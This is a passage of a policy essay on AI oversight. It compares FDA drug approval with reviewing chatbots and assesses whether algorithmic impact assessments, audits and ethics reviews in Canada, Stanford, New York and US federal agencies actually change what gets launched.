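US medicines law has used two of the five rules. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly asked for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Without those requests, the drug could have gone on sale in the US by default. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

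Medicines are easier to approve than chatbots in several ways. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a chatbot overnight. A drug trial measures particular outcomes in patients with a particular disease, but people use a general assistant for thousands of purposes. A doctor usually decides who gets a prescription drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The FDA also aims to complete a standard review in about ten months. A developer releasing models as often as Google did in the autumn would release 25 in that time.

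Two of the FDA's methods would still be useful. The first is approving a plan for future changes to an AI medical device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each update that follows the plan. An AI panel could similarly approve a homework chatbot along with tests that every new version must pass. The second is a trial before the full launch. A developer could offer the chatbot to a few hundred consenting families and give the results to the panel, which would learn more about emotional dependence from them than from documents.

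FDA reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious. They can expect blame if they approve a harmful drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one attract less attention. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed both kinds of mistake in a 2019 study and concluded that the usual standard of proof was much too strict for drugs against some deadly diseases, such as pancreatic cancer. AI reviewers would face similar pressure. Parents could blame them if a homework chatbot they approved harmed a child, but if they refused one that would have taught a child fractions, the child would have no way of knowing it would have helped.

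## Do impact assessments change what gets launched?

Most impact assessment schemes don't include a veto. Their supporters expect people who have to write down a system's risks to build a better system.

An assessment could succeed in four ways: the developer changes the design, the developer cancels the launch, fewer people are harmed afterwards, or the public learns something useful. A completed form is not evidence of any of these. If the makers of the homework chatbot write that it will refer distressed children to an adult, they may have decided this months earlier, or they may never do it. To credit the assessment, we would need to know what they would have launched without it. Counting forms can also miss successes, because a team that drops a bad idea halfway through usually publishes nothing.

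### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the longest-running compulsory scheme. Since 2019, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for the civil service, has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people or businesses.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. Officials answer the questions, and the percentage of risk points determines the system's level. The approval rules in the table come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

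| Level | Risk score | Outside experts | Final decision by a person? | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Not required | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Not required | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | Required | The department's top civil servant |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Required | The Treasury Board |

The assessment deducts 15% from a system's risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points (53%) is at level III, but with 62 mitigation points its score falls to 76.5 (45%), which is level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision or its top civil servant to approve the system. It is odd that describing some safeguards lets a department avoid others, although good safeguards should count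 for something. With the deduction, a system needs about 151 risk points to reach level IV.

The scoring can also make a system look safer when the department knows less about it. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about safeguards, but it can understate the danger when the question is about risk.

Peer review could correct such answers, since reviewers start by checking the questionnaire and the level. But according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns departments against reviewing each other's systems. Reviewers can report problems serious enough to require changes before launch, but they have no veto. The department can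 reject their recommendations if it gives a reason, and it must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

### What the Canadian scheme covers

The rules apply to about 97 federal institutions and to no private products, so they would not cover the homework chatbot. They cover generative AI only when it contributes to a decision about somebody. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officials, but not one that directs the public to government websites.

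The rules also cover ordinary software that summarises files for a decision-maker, so departments can't avoid them by saying that a system isn't AI. A system's age can matter more, because the rules generally cover systems from before April 2020 only if a department has significantly modified them. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to summarise visa applications since 2018, and says that it is based on Excel and makes no decisions itself.

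Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report from the early years that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. By 2024 there were 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The number may have risen since, because *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting US guidance on AI risk to Canada, reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

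The total number of government AI systems is much larger. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025. About 39% were in production, and 86% were for internal use. Many of them, such as transcription tools, probably don't need an assessment, so dividing 18 by 409 doesn't give a compliance rate. *Canada's proposed AI Register* (Scassa) suggests linking each system to its assessment where one is available. Readers could then spot missing assessments, particularly if the register also showed which systems need one.

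Even when an assessment is published, the people it concerns may learn very little from it. The immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by risk, and has published both its assessment and the peer review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, but applicants were still trying to work out from one another's cases how officials decide. The assessment also failed to capture the harm of long waits. People who post on Reddit may be more confused or unhappy than other applicants, but the study is a good reason not to assume that publishing an assessment is enough to inform the public.

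Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again just before they launch it, but the government tells them to publish only the second version. Publishing both would give better evidence about design, because readers could see what had changed in between.

### Stanford's condition on research money

Stanford University has better evidence on whether reviews change plans, although its scheme covers research rather than products. From 2020, one of its AI institutes withheld grants until researchers had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants described their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and at least two academics from different fields commented on each proposal.

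*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a further response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41, so the review didn't stop any project. The institute also kept the right to fund projects against the panel's advice.

One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel pointed out that a tutor trained to keep pupils engaged might focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect poorer pupils, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher, testing the system with diverse groups, and working with experts on educational equity.

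Other commitments were weaker. The panel asked a team developing workplace stress sensors how it would prevent oppressive employers from using them for surveillance. The team eventually promised to explain its privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project. That might influence other researchers but would do little to restrain an employer.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey about the review, and 58% of them said it had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those who had to respond to the panel. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects that didn't reply, the share across all 35 would be about 38%. All respondents were willing to go through the process again.

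These opinions came from researchers who had just received funding, and some had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of how the researchers had approached ethics beforehand. They planned to look at each project again in its annual grant report, which would better test whether the researchers kept their promises.

The panel's early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began requiring applicants to state a principle for dealing with each risk and show where they had applied it in the design. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders tend to ask about public benefit in ordinary grant applications, so applicants have little incentive to mention possible harm.

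A company would probably resist such advice more than these researchers did, because it might have to give up a profitable feature, while the researchers could add a test or a collaborator at modest cost.

### New York's hiring law

When companies decide whether an audit rule applies to them, few may publish audits. This happened under Local Law 144, New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers, and just 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

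Employers can easily avoid the law because it covers hiring software only if they rely on the software's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

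Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law only requires the employer to publish the figure.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. The city's penalties come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. Employers later published more audits, and another team had collected 116 by early November 2024.

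Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, was weak too. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the responsible city agency had found only one. The city has a similar problem with its own software, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

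New York City's law on AI hiring tools led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This is the closest thing in New York to a cancelled launch, but it isn't clear that applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also discriminate.

Applicants also got little useful information. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

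### Federal agencies and environmental reviews

In April 2025 the White House budget office ordered US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply or stop using them, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

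This rule is stronger than New York's because agencies are supposed to switch off systems that don't comply. But they only have to publish lists of their systems and summaries of waivers, not the assessments. If a system disappears from a list, it may have failed its assessment, or the agency may have run out of money for it.

US agencies have carried out environmental reviews since 1970, so there has been much more time to study their effects than those of AI impact assessments. Yet in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found little data on what these reviews cost and mostly qualitative information on their benefits. AI regulators should therefore decide what to measure before an assessment scheme starts.

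### Why assessments become box-ticking

Critics say people learn to fill in this kind of paperwork without reconsidering the project. Das, Tessono and colleagues similarly fear that Canada's register could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". The same five weaknesses recur across these schemes, and each has a plausible remedy.

| Weakness | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
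| The assessment comes too late | A consultation paper on Canada's rules listed the timing of publication among the problems | Require a first version before the team collects data or signs a contract, and publish both versions |
| Organisations classify themselves | New York employers decide whether they need an audit | Make them publish a reasoned claim of exemption, and penalise false ones |
| The criteria are vague | New York's rules leave it to auditors to decide what evidence to collect | Fix the tests, the data and the pass mark beforehand |
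| Nobody follows up | Stanford researchers made promises about work they had not yet done | Give each promise a deadline and hold back some of the money until somebody has checked it |
| The model changes | Canada needs no new assessment for retraining that doesn't "significantly" affect a system | Repeat the same tests after every update, and reopen the assessment if the results get worse |

The consultation paper is GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which also lists peer review and periodic review as challenges. The point about evidence in New York comes from Cen and Alur. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it does not clearly define key terms.

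Fixed tests would probably help most, because they can show that a confident assessment was wrong. Amsterdam spent years developing software to select welfare applications for investigation, and consulted experts and welfare recipients. An early version was biased against migrants. The city corrected it, but abandoned the project after a live pilot in 2023 revealed new differences between groups. In this clear case of a cancelled launch, the decisive evidence came from the pilot rather than the paperwork.

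Remedies also cost money, and a small developer can't run a pilot for every change. It makes sense to keep the most demanding remedies for products where a wrong assessment could cause serious harm.

### Habits and records

Defenders of impact assessments reply that critics overlook effects that occur before the review. A team that has to explain its risks every year may start thinking about them earlier and drop bad ideas before anyone fills in a form. The Stanford researchers' willingness to return fits this argument, but we would expect the same if the review were merely painless. Comparing teams' first proposals before and after a few years of assessments would be a fairer test.

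The argument about records has better support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate and partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The assessment had not stopped the police from using the system, but it gave the judges something specific to find fault with.

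Published records help researchers and journalists too. A research team could criticise the government's account of Canada's visa software only because the immigration department had published its impact assessment.

But records are much less useful to people who can't act on them. New York's hiring law gives job applicants no right to sue, so an applicant who discovers that an employer has skipped its audit can only complain to the city agency. State auditors found 17 possible violations where that agency had found one.
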